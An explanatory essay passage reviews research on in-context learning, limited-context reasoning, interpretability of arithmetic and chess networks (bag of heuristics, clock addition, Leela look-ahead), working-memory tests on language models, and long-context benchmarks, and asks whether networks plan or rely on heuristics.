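Grammar is a fixed set of rules that a network can store in its weights. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied a more general ability called in-context learning, in which a network learns an unfamiliar task from examples while its weights stay the same.

In one experiment, researchers made thousands of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pictures differently and shuffled the labels, so that every picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The network saw up to 99 labelled pictures from one task and had to label the next. When trained on few tasks, it memorised them, and with more it learned to recognise which training task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks, it learned a method that also worked on new ones, in line with other findings on task diversity.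 Although trained only on digits, it could then sort pictures of clothing into ten categories with 62% accuracy after seeing 99 labelled examples, compared with 10% for guessing.

Kirsch and colleagues then compared several kinds of network and varied how much information each could carry forward from the examples in its working state. The size of this state predicted performance better than the number of weights did. Different kinds of network performed about equally well when their working states were the same size, even if their numbers of weights were very different.

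A recurrent network has to store all its information about earlier inputs in one fixed-size set of numbers. With 256 numbers, it has fewer than three per example after 99 examples. A transformer keeps separate activations for every example in every layer, so with four layers and 256 numbers per example in each layer, it has 256 × 4 × 99 = 101,376. In the experiment, a common type of recurrent network got 25% right on new digit tasks, while the transformer got 74%.

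Recognising a familiar task takes very little working state. A network that has memorised 8,192 tasks needs only log2(8,192) = 13 bits to identify the current one, because the details are in its weights. A network that learns the task from scratch must use its working state to hold what it has learned from the pictures. A small working state therefore suits memorised tasks better than the general method, which needs a large one.

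This is evidence against the argument about human limits, though it has gaps. Labelling pictures involves no planning, and the poor scores of networks with little working state do not show which method those networks learned instead. Different kinds of network also differ in both how easily they train and how much they can hold.

### Reasoning with a few pages of notes

Models that write out their reasoning can normally refer back to all of it. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train some models to reason while, at regular intervals, losing most of what they have written. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely.

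Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, did this with a model of 1.5 billion weights and about 40,000 competition-level maths problems. The model first reasons for about 8,000 tokens. The software then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model carries on for another 4,000. With up to four deletions, it can reason for

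8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens

while seeing only about 8,000 at any time.

On three maths competitions, the model trained with deletions matched or slightly beat one that started from the same weights and trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. It also scored 5.5 percentage points higher than a model limited to 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total. Tripling the amount of reasoning therefore helped, but there was no further gain from also tripling the working state, the text kept in view. When the researchers let the models reason for longer than they had in training, the model with deletions kept improving up to about 128,000 tokens, while the one with full context levelled off.

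A model that saw 4,000 tokens at a time did slightly worse than the one that saw 8,000, and a model that saw 2,000 was clearly less accurate, although training still helped. These limits are loose by human standards. Aghajohari and colleagues equate 8,000 tokens to nearly 20 textbook pages, so the model was more like a person with a short notebook than a person holding four chunks in mind.

The deletions may not have changed the model's strategy much. Before this training, the same model did about as well with deletions as without, and so did much larger models when they could see 16,000 tokens. Their reasoning seems to have depended mostly on recent notes, perhaps because models learn from people's written reasoning, in which people tend to restate the results they need. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that training with a limited context could make reasoning more abstract, with a few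 tokens standing for a broad idea. That would be much like chunking, but they have not observed it.

Solving a crossword requires remembering every word already filled in, but in these tests a model lost any word it had not recently written down again. Models without special training did about as well on 7-by-7 grids when their older notes were deleted as when they were kept, but deletion made them do worse on 14-by-14 grids.

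The agent in *MEM1* (2025), by Zhou, Qu and colleagues, has to select more actively what to keep. An agent is a model that can take actions, and this one searches for information to answer several questions in one task. At each turn it writes a summary of what it has found and what it should do next. The software then deletes the previous summary, the previous search and its results, leaving the original questions and the latest turn. If the agent has answered three of 16 questions and has just found the fourth answer, it must copy the first three answers into its new summary or it will lose them.

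Zhou and colleagues rewarded the agent only for correct answers, not for short summaries, yet its memory use stayed almost constant. After training on tasks with two questions, it could handle tasks with 16. On these it scored 3.5 times as high as a standard model twice its size and used 3.7 times less memory. The larger model had not received the same training, so the difference in scores does not show that forgetting helped. But the jump from two questions to 16 suggests that the agent learned a reusable way to manage its notes.

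Deciding what to write down is a general skill, and a model with unlimited room would have less reason to learn it, which gives some support to the argument about human limits. But the skill is different from planning, because an agent can keep excellent notes while choosing each search by habit. *InftyThink+* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for a related method of reasoning in stages, and some products now summarise a conversation when the context window fills.

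### Learning in context or in the weights

Training also does less to store a task in a network's weights when the network can work the task out in context. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, explain that smaller errors lead to smaller weight changes. If a network is guessing between two answers, it gives the correct one a probability of 0.5, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it has worked out the rule from examples in its context and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, its error is only 0.05, and the signal that changes the weights is ten times weaker.

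They tested this with a task based on an experiment on people. Items differ in two features, such as the length and angle of a line, and belong to one of two categories, A or B. Sometimes a simple rule separates the categories, such as short lines being A and long lines being B. Sometimes both features matter and no simple rule works. People learn a simple rule better if they see all the A items before the B items. When there is no simple rule, they learn better if the items are mixed.

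A network that learned only by changing its weights always did better with mixed items, because when items were grouped, learning the later group overwrote what it had learned from the earlier one. Russin and colleagues then trained networks on many tasks with simple rules, which taught them to learn such rules in context. Like people, these networks learned simple rules better from grouped items and did better with mixed items when there was no simple rule. When there was no simple rule, the networks made errors and changed their weights. The advantage for grouped items is partly built in, since the researchers had also grouped the items in the earlier training tasks.

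Learning in context leaves little behind in the weights. Russin and colleagues point to a similar trade-off in people, who later remember less of the material they could hold in working memory while learning it. So a large working state could lead a system to store fewer special cases, though in a language model this can happen only during training. The argument implies instead that a model with a long context window will rely on more special cases.

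A large working state is also hard to learn to use. *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints* describes an experiment that varied only how many symbols a transformer had to track at once. The transformer had full access to everything it had seen, but the task was still harder to learn when there were more symbols to track. The researchers suggest that human working memory may be small partly because managing more items is too hard to learn. Frankland and colleagues traced the limit to interference between similar codes, a different explanation that also doesn't depend on a lack of room.

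A network's behavior depends on how it stores its working state as well as how much it can hold. In *Decoding the Enigma*, Sikarwar and Zhang (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers on ten memory tasks from psychology, and the recurrent networks behaved more like people. So a result from a transformer with a shortened memory may not carry over to people.

### Changing working state and nothing else

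None of these experiments varies working state alone and then checks whether the network has learned to search. To do so, researchers could train identical networks on the same trips through the town with 100 places and let them write notes before each answer. One network could reread only its last ten notes and another its last 1,000. Researchers would have to equalize the computation per trip, because a network with fewer notes to reread would otherwise do less.

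After training, the researchers would close a road and ask for routes around it. A network that relied on a table would often still send the driver to the closed road. A network could find a good detour by using a simple learned rule instead of searching, so the researchers would also have to look for candidate routes in its notes and activations, then change one to see whether the answer changed. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn unfamiliar reinforcement-learning tasks in context, and its set-up might be adapted for this experiment.

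If the argument about human limits applies to networks, the network with ten notes should search more than the one with 1,000. The opposite should happen if search needs room for half-explored options. Beyond about 100 notes, adding more should make little difference, because the search never has to store more than the town's 100 places.

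## Evidence from inside trained networks

A correct answer alone does not show whether a network looked it up or worked it out, so some researchers examine the calculations inside the network. They have found specialised heuristics and more general procedures, sometimes in the same network.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Inside a transformer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and neurons respond to patterns in the information at a single token. Researchers try to find which of these parts form the circuit for a particular task.

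Researchers can test part of a network with activation patching. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. Researchers run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record its activations. They then rerun the first problem, replacing one part's activations with the recorded ones. If 158 becomes much less likely, that part carries information the model needs. Researchers can also switch a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many problems.

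A third tool is the probe, a small program that learns to read a fact from a network's activations. Probes provide weaker evidence, because the fact may be present without affecting the answer. A probe may also respond to something correlated with the fact. *Searching for Search*, an essay about search in transformers, gives the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network that might instead be responding to the number of pieces on the board.

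### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) looked for the circuit that does arithmetic in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B), working mainly with Llama3-8B. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where neurons in the second half of the network raise the score of the correct answer. When the researchers replaced all activations outside this circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance.

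For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder. It takes several of these rules together to produce the answer. For example, if one rule supports numbers from 150 to 180, another supports numbers ending in 8, and a third supports numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 gets support from all three.

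Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that matched the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was limited because other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem did much more damage. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

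### Addition on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave the models all 10,000 addition problems that pair two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by its position along a line and around four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 27 and 57 share a position because both end in 7.

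Adding two numbers then works like turning the hand of a clock. For 27 + 58, the hand on the circle of ten makes seven tenths of a turn and then eight tenths. That is one and a half turns, so it stops halfway round, at 5, which is the last digit of the answer. On the circle of 100, the hand makes 0.27 of a turn and then 0.58, and stops at 85. The numbers 85 and 185 share a position on every circle, but they have different positions on the line. The small network that showed grokking on clock arithmetic used a similar method.

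To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real activations for one of the numbers with an idealised version built from the line and circles. The replacement had at most 86% of the effect of restoring the real activations. In GPT-J, 1% of the neurons could complete 80% of the sums by themselves. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with formulas based on the line and circles, about 75% of that performance remained.

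They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers into a sum, and they accept that the clock method may be only one of several the models use. Their evidence for the clock method was weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The line and circles also explained multiplication and division less well than addition.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | All four operations, with numbers up to about 1,000 in Llama3-8B | Mainly addition of numbers from 0 to 99 |
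| Proposed method | Many simple rules that add up | Turning positions on circles |
| Share explained | The circuit keeps 96% of performance, and 91% of its main neurons fit a type of rule | Formulas for the main neurons in GPT-J keep about 75% of those neurons' performance |

The percentages measure different things, so they do not show which account is better. The 96% figure means that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the network, not that heuristics explain 96% of what those parts do.

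The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads the circle of ten responds to every answer with the same last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about remainders. A neuron that reads the circle of 100 would respond to a broad range of answers. The accounts still differ on whether the network first computes the sum and then reads it off or many rules contribute independently, and neither study settles this.

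A model may also use both heuristics and exact calculation, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found such a mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5.

The rules for arithmetic are broader than they sound. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and computer code. All three formats shared a small set of important neurons. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Those activations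 may already have contained the answer, so this is better evidence that the formats share neurons than that the neurons do the whole calculation.

These models have enough room to store a full table of answers, so lack of storage does not explain why they don't use one. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers with an answer of up to 1,000. At 10 bits each, the answers would take 5 million bits, less than 0.02% of what 8 billion weights can hold at 3.6 bits per weight. A more likely reason is that most of these sums appeared too rarely in the training data for the models to memorise them.

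### Strong chess without a search program

Chess is a better place than addition to look for search, because players usually have to consider future moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish, a chess program that searches. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions, estimating the chance of winning after that move. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. When it plays, it rates every legal move and the software picks the one with the highest rating, without trying out any replies.

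In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in training. The network cannot have memorised the training data, because it can hold only about 1 billion bits, at 3.6 bits per weight. Each estimate in the data was one of 128 values, or 7 bits, so storing them all would take up to 107 billion bits.

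This is amortised optimisation on a large scale, since Stockfish did the searching before the network played. The network was weaker than Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the same 50 milliseconds per move and was rated about 400 points higher in a tournament between programs. Smaller networks did worse, solving 88.9% of the puzzles with 9 million weights and 94.5% with 136 million.

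"Without search" here means only that no separate program looks through possible moves. The network might still look ahead internally, and Ruoss and colleagues did not test this.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in a similar network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the 109-million-weight network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the search program that normally works alongside it. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which makes it easier to see where it stores information about a move.

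In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers patched in activations for h4 from a slightly different position. The network became much less likely to choose the knight move, even though the rook would not reach h4 until White's next turn. Over 22,500 puzzles, patching the square this later move lands on had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the unrelated squares was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

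An attention head also carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting this connection had an effect as large as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. A probe could identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

The three findings together are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that a weaker network could not solve, so they don't know how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle, while search in the usual sense would require comparing several.

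*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined more moves and more lines of play. The network held some information about the player's third and fourth moves, though the signal for the fourth was faint. Cruz then used puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it compares them. However, different attention heads mattered for different kinds of position, such as those with and without a checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

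A newer version of Leela seems to assess candidate moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its activations down into features, such as "a rook defends this square", and identified the 100 that most influenced each move. The sets for the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when it rated one clearly higher. The network has activations for all 64 squares at once, so it doesn't need to examine one line at a time, as a human player does.

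### When a heuristic overrides look-ahead

Even a network that looks ahead can choose its move by a heuristic. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move the older Leela network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final layer chose another. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found still mattered, and a probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy.

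Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contained a general preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The preference may well help in ordinary games, where sacrifices work less often than in these puzzles.

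Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler mistake. In one position, White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability rose to 92%. A player who reliably looked one move ahead would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

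If the argument about long context windows is right, a system built from heuristics will fail when no rule fits. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested this on a network with 270 million weights, after removing certain kinds of position from its training data, such as boards with three white queens. In puzzles of these kinds, the network still made a legal move 99.6% of the time and found the best move 68% of the time, compared with 71% in familiar puzzles. On very strange invented boards, with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90% of the time but chose the best move only 2% of the time, so its ability to follow the rules of chess had carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves.

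### Rhymes, graphs and tangled networks

Language models can also prepare for words they have not yet written. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

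The model therefore chose an ending first and then chose the words before it to fit, which is a simple form of working towards a goal. The experiment provides less evidence about how the model found the ending. "Rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with "carrot", so the model could have found it by association, without searching through many alternatives.

Finding a route through a network is a clearer example of search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to choose the next step on a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. The transformers learned to do this when given suitable training examples. For each point, they stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer enlarged these sets by combining them.

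This method uses resources very differently from a person tracing one route at a time. In the town with 100 places, suppose each layer doubles the distance the sets cover, from one step to two, four, eight and then 16. Four doublings would cover any ten-step trip. But the network would have to record, for each of the 100 places, which of the 100 can be reached from it, or 10,000 yes-or-no facts. The method saves steps by using a large working state, which a person who can hold only four chunks does not have.

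Saparov and colleagues also found that the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Neither adding weights nor letting the transformers write out their search step by step solved this. So more long-term storage and more room for notes were not enough to produce reliable search, at least in small networks trained only on this task.

How a network learns may affect its internal organisation more than its size does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing a small network that draws a particular picture, such as a skull: ordinary gradient descent, and a website where visitors repeatedly chose which of several slightly altered pictures to develop further. Both kinds of network drew the same picture, but the ones from the website were much better organised. For example, changing one weight in the website's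 skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the networks from gradient descent distorted several parts of the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because unrelated ideas interfere with each other. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to generalise. Their experiments used tiny networks that each drew one picture, so the claim about large models remains a hypothesis.

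### A giant lookup table of small circuits

These findings can be interpreted by thinking of a language model as a giant lookup table that contains short calculations instead of answers. Each calculation is a shallow circuit, meaning it needs only a few steps in a row. Circuits can share neurons, so a network may hold many more circuits than it has neurons. They can also pass results to each other, from layer to layer and token to token. A model like this could be very capable without planning much. If its first approach to a problem failed, it would tend to try another familiar approach instead of using the details of the failure to work out a new one.

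This fits the bag of heuristics well, but simple parts can combine into a complicated system. Each switch in a computer chip does almost nothing, yet together the switches can run a chess program that searches. Shallow circuits can also be general. The clock method for addition takes few steps, and it works across a whole range of numbers without relying on memorised sums.

The lookup-table picture also depends on how much information a model can carry from one token to the next. Later tokens can use both the earlier tokens and their activations. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, which seems too little for a half-finished search, but its activations contain thousands of numbers per layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably used such activations to keep "rabbit" available while it wrote the rest of the line.

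People have a small working memory and also rely mostly on heuristics, as chess masters do when a familiar pattern suggests a move, but they can still plan when they need to. So people, and perhaps models, can search despite having many heuristics and a narrow channel between steps. If so, the difference between them may be how often and how well they search, which is much harder to measure than whether they search at all.

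### Different tasks and different training

The use of heuristics for arithmetic is weak evidence about whether models search on other tasks, because arithmetic requires little search. A fixed calculation can produce the one correct answer to a sum, without comparing alternative plans. Nikankin and colleagues also studied answers that the model gave in a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning could carry out a search over many tokens, even if each step used a heuristic.

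Researchers may also miss a search that takes an unexpected form. *Searching for Search* notes that a network might search over threats or constraints instead of complete moves, much as people do. A probe for complete moves would then find nothing. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake, because Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types of rule that people had defined in advance.

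None of these studies shows that the amount of memory determined which method a network learned. The closest thing to a comparison of long-term stores is in arithmetic, where models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights all seemed to use similar rules, but those models also differed in their training. In chess, the same weights can support different ways of choosing a move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined Maia, a chess network with an adjustable skill level. At higher levels, deeper layers contributed more to finding knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once.

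Context windows played almost no part in the arithmetic and chess results, because the inputs were so short that a million-token window would not have helped. Nikankin and colleagues used arithmetic problems four tokens long, Leela receives 64 squares, and the chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues receives 79 tokens.

Leela, which has 109 million weights, shows clear signs of look-ahead, while language models with billions of weights use heuristics for sums. This contrast would be expected if a small long-term store encouraged search, but differences in task and training could also explain it. Looking ahead helps in chess but not in addition. Leela also learned from moves that a search program had chosen, so its training would have favoured look-ahead whatever its size.

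## Tests of how models use long contexts, and what deployed agents do

The argument about long context windows rests on the only partly true assumption that room for a million tokens frees a model from the limits of human working memory. Models can repeat back far more than a person can, and the best ones can find almost any passage in a full window. But they have more trouble keeping similar things apart, and some tasks need more than a million tokens.

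### From three letters to fifty digits

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and reports whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. In the sequence Z, X, Z, Q, X with n = 2, only the second Z is a match. With n = 3, the person has to remember the last three letters in order and drop the oldest each time a new one appears. People typically do much worse with n = 3 than with n = 2.

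Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Each sequence had 24 letters and eight matches, so a model that never reported a match would be right two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore used d′, a measure that compares correct reports of a match with false ones. Guessing scores 0. A model that catches half of the matches and wrongly reports a match on 16% of the other letters scores about 1, which the researchers took as the limit of a model's capacity. ChatGPT's score fell to about 1 at n = 3, so its limit looked much like a person's.

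In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights and again found n-back scores close to human ones. But the same models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. Copying is easy for a transformer because it can look up what came after the last digit it wrote. Reversing the order was harder, and the models' accuracy on lists of 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%, though people can reverse only about five digits.

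### Holding a number without writing it down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, object that the n-back task does not test a model's working memory, because the earlier letters are still in the context window and the model, unlike a person, can reread them. They argue that a fair test must require a model to hold something that isn't in the text, and they ran three such tests on 17 models.

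In the number-guessing test, each conversation began with the model apparently agreeing that it had thought of a number from 1 to 10. The researchers then asked whether it was a particular number, testing each of the ten 200 times, each time in a fresh conversation. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1. For most of the models the total was almost 0, because they nearly always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but this looks like luck, since its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.005 for numbers from 1 to 40.

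In another test, a model had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When every question named the object, it still contradicted itself in 158 games. Most of the contradictions therefore had a cause other than forgetting the object, such as inconsistent judgements about size and weight.

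The third test was a number trick. The model had to think of four numbers, repeat them, then shuffle and discard some until two were left. The steps ensure that these two are identical. Models that answered straight away gave two identical numbers in at most 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, gave identical numbers in every trial, and o3-mini did in 97%, but o4-mini did in only 36%.

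Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" in its activations before it began the line that ended with that word, so a model can evidently hold something it has not yet written when this helps with the text that follows. Huang and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that language models lack human-like working memory. The models they tested failed to settle on a hidden item when asked to and then work with it over several turns. This suggests that a model may have very little room for a half-finished plan when it answers immediately, though it has a great deal when it can write notes.

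### When old information gets in the way

Models can miss an answer that is in the text when the text also contains similar material. Suppose a patient's record gives her blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a doctor wants the latest reading. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested a larger version of this problem by giving models a stream of words from 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, and asking for the latest word in each. Every category had between 3 and 400 words, so the longest streams had 46 × 400 = 18,400 entries.

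Accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. For example, if a model's accuracy falls ten percentage points when the number of updates goes from 5 to 10, it falls about ten more when the number goes from 200 to 400. Most wrong answers were earlier words from the right category. Under the heaviest loads, models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

The length of the text does not explain this. In streams of equal length, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of its answers were right when it had to report all 46. Telling models to ignore the old entries barely helped. Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no detectable difference, though size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation between models.

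People also confuse old and new information, but their accuracy levels off instead of continuing to fall. Wang and Sun suggest that people can detach an outdated value from its label before storing a new one. In a transformer, all the old values stay in the window and compete with the latest one. A clerk could solve the problem with a table of only 46 values, overwriting one at each update. A model can't overwrite anything in its window, so it would have to write the new value further down and still ignore the old one.

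De Langis and colleagues found a similar weakness with rules. In their card-sorting task, a player has to discover from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People usually sort 70–80% of the cards correctly. All the models did much worse, even when the instructions included a strategy for noticing a change, and reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. These models are small by current standards, but having a perfect record of past feedback did not help them abandon an outdated rule, as the commuter has to when her bridge closes.

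### Mixing up shapes and colours

Frankland and colleagues predicted that models with reusable codes for features would have trouble with several objects at once. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues, including Frankland, tested this on models that accept both images and text, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models always found a green circle among red ones, even when there were 50 red circles. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell sharply as the researchers added more. Colour alone identified the green circle, but to find the green L, the models had to keep track of which colour belonged to which shape.

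The models could also count up to about five objects accurately but did badly with six or more. People have a similar limit of four to six when they judge a number at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. This fits the idea that overlapping codes cause the errors, because a limit on the number of objects alone would not depend on what they looked like.

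People avoid such errors by looking at one object at a time, and models can learn to do the same. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studied Molmo, which was trained to write down each object's coordinates before giving a total. Its attention moved from object to object in step with the coordinates, although nobody had trained the attention directly. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, it carried on from the later object and skipped those in between. It therefore seems to follow a set order and keep track of its place. Training three other models to point in this way removed their binding errors and helped them with unfamiliar scenes.

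This resembles the argument about human limits more closely than the tests on text do. A model that can't take in a whole scene without confusion does better with a short routine (look at one object, record it, move on), which works for any number of objects. But the limit comes from interference, not from a lack of room. The researchers also chose the routine and trained the models to follow it, and finding objects in a picture is much simpler than planning a route.

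### Finding one passage and combining many

In early tests of long contexts, a model had to find a single sentence hidden in a long document. Models soon became nearly perfect at this, but their scores were a poor guide to how well they did other tasks. In 2025 the company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on very simple tasks. Harder tests require a model to follow a chain of references or gather information from many places. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compares leading models on question answering and summarization as well as retrieval.

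One of the harder retrieval tests is the eight-needle version of MRCR. A long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. This tests interference as well as retrieval. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected results in March, and OpenAI published newer ones in September:

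| Reported in 2026 | Model | Length of text in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

On this task, the best model's effective context is now almost as long as its window. But the task uses only eight similar passages, far fewer than the 400 outdated values in Wang and Sun's test, so the result does not show that interference has disappeared.

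The GraphWalks test requires a model to combine many facts. The model receives a list of links between points that fills its context window, and must find the points a certain number of steps from a starting point. The driver would need the same outward search to find her way around the town with 100 places, but the map here is far larger. In an easier version, the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one. Answers are graded by F1, a score that is lowered by both missing and wrong answers. If a model should name ten points and names eight of them plus two wrong ones, it scores 80.

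Agentpedia reports the results for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026). With 1 million tokens, the model scored 97.5 on direct links but 79.4 on the outward search. The text was equally long in both tests, so most of the difference probably comes from having to combine several steps. With 256,000 tokens, the model scored 91.1 on the outward search. Even the lowest of these scores is far beyond what a person could do without paper. A large working state thus makes an exhaustive search possible, contrary to what the argument leads one to expect. But the question tells the model to search, so the test measures whether a model can search exhaustively, not whether it tends to.

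Context windows are still growing. On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic released a model with a window of 4 million tokens. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), it scores 92.6% at that length on RULER, a set of mostly artificial retrieval and tracing tasks, and 68% on LongBench v2, which requires more reasoning about real documents. The LongBench questions are harder regardless of length, so the length of the text doesn't necessarily explain the lower score.

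### Thousands of examples in one prompt

A long window also lets a model work from thousands of solved examples. It could infer a general rule from them, or find the examples most like the new case and copy their answers. Evidence of copying would directly support the idea that models rely on a broad store of special cases.

Amanda Bertsch and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. One of their tasks was to sort questions from bank customers into 77 types. A model might see "My card hasn't arrived" with the label "card arrival", along with up to 2,000 other examples, before labeling "Where is my new card?" Accuracy kept rising as the number of examples grew into the hundreds or thousands.

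Bertsch and colleagues then let each example draw only on a small group of its neighbours, so the model could not build up a rule as it read. Only the new question could draw on all the examples. Accuracy stayed nearly as high. They concluded that most of the benefit came from looking back at similar examples, and little from learning the task as a whole.

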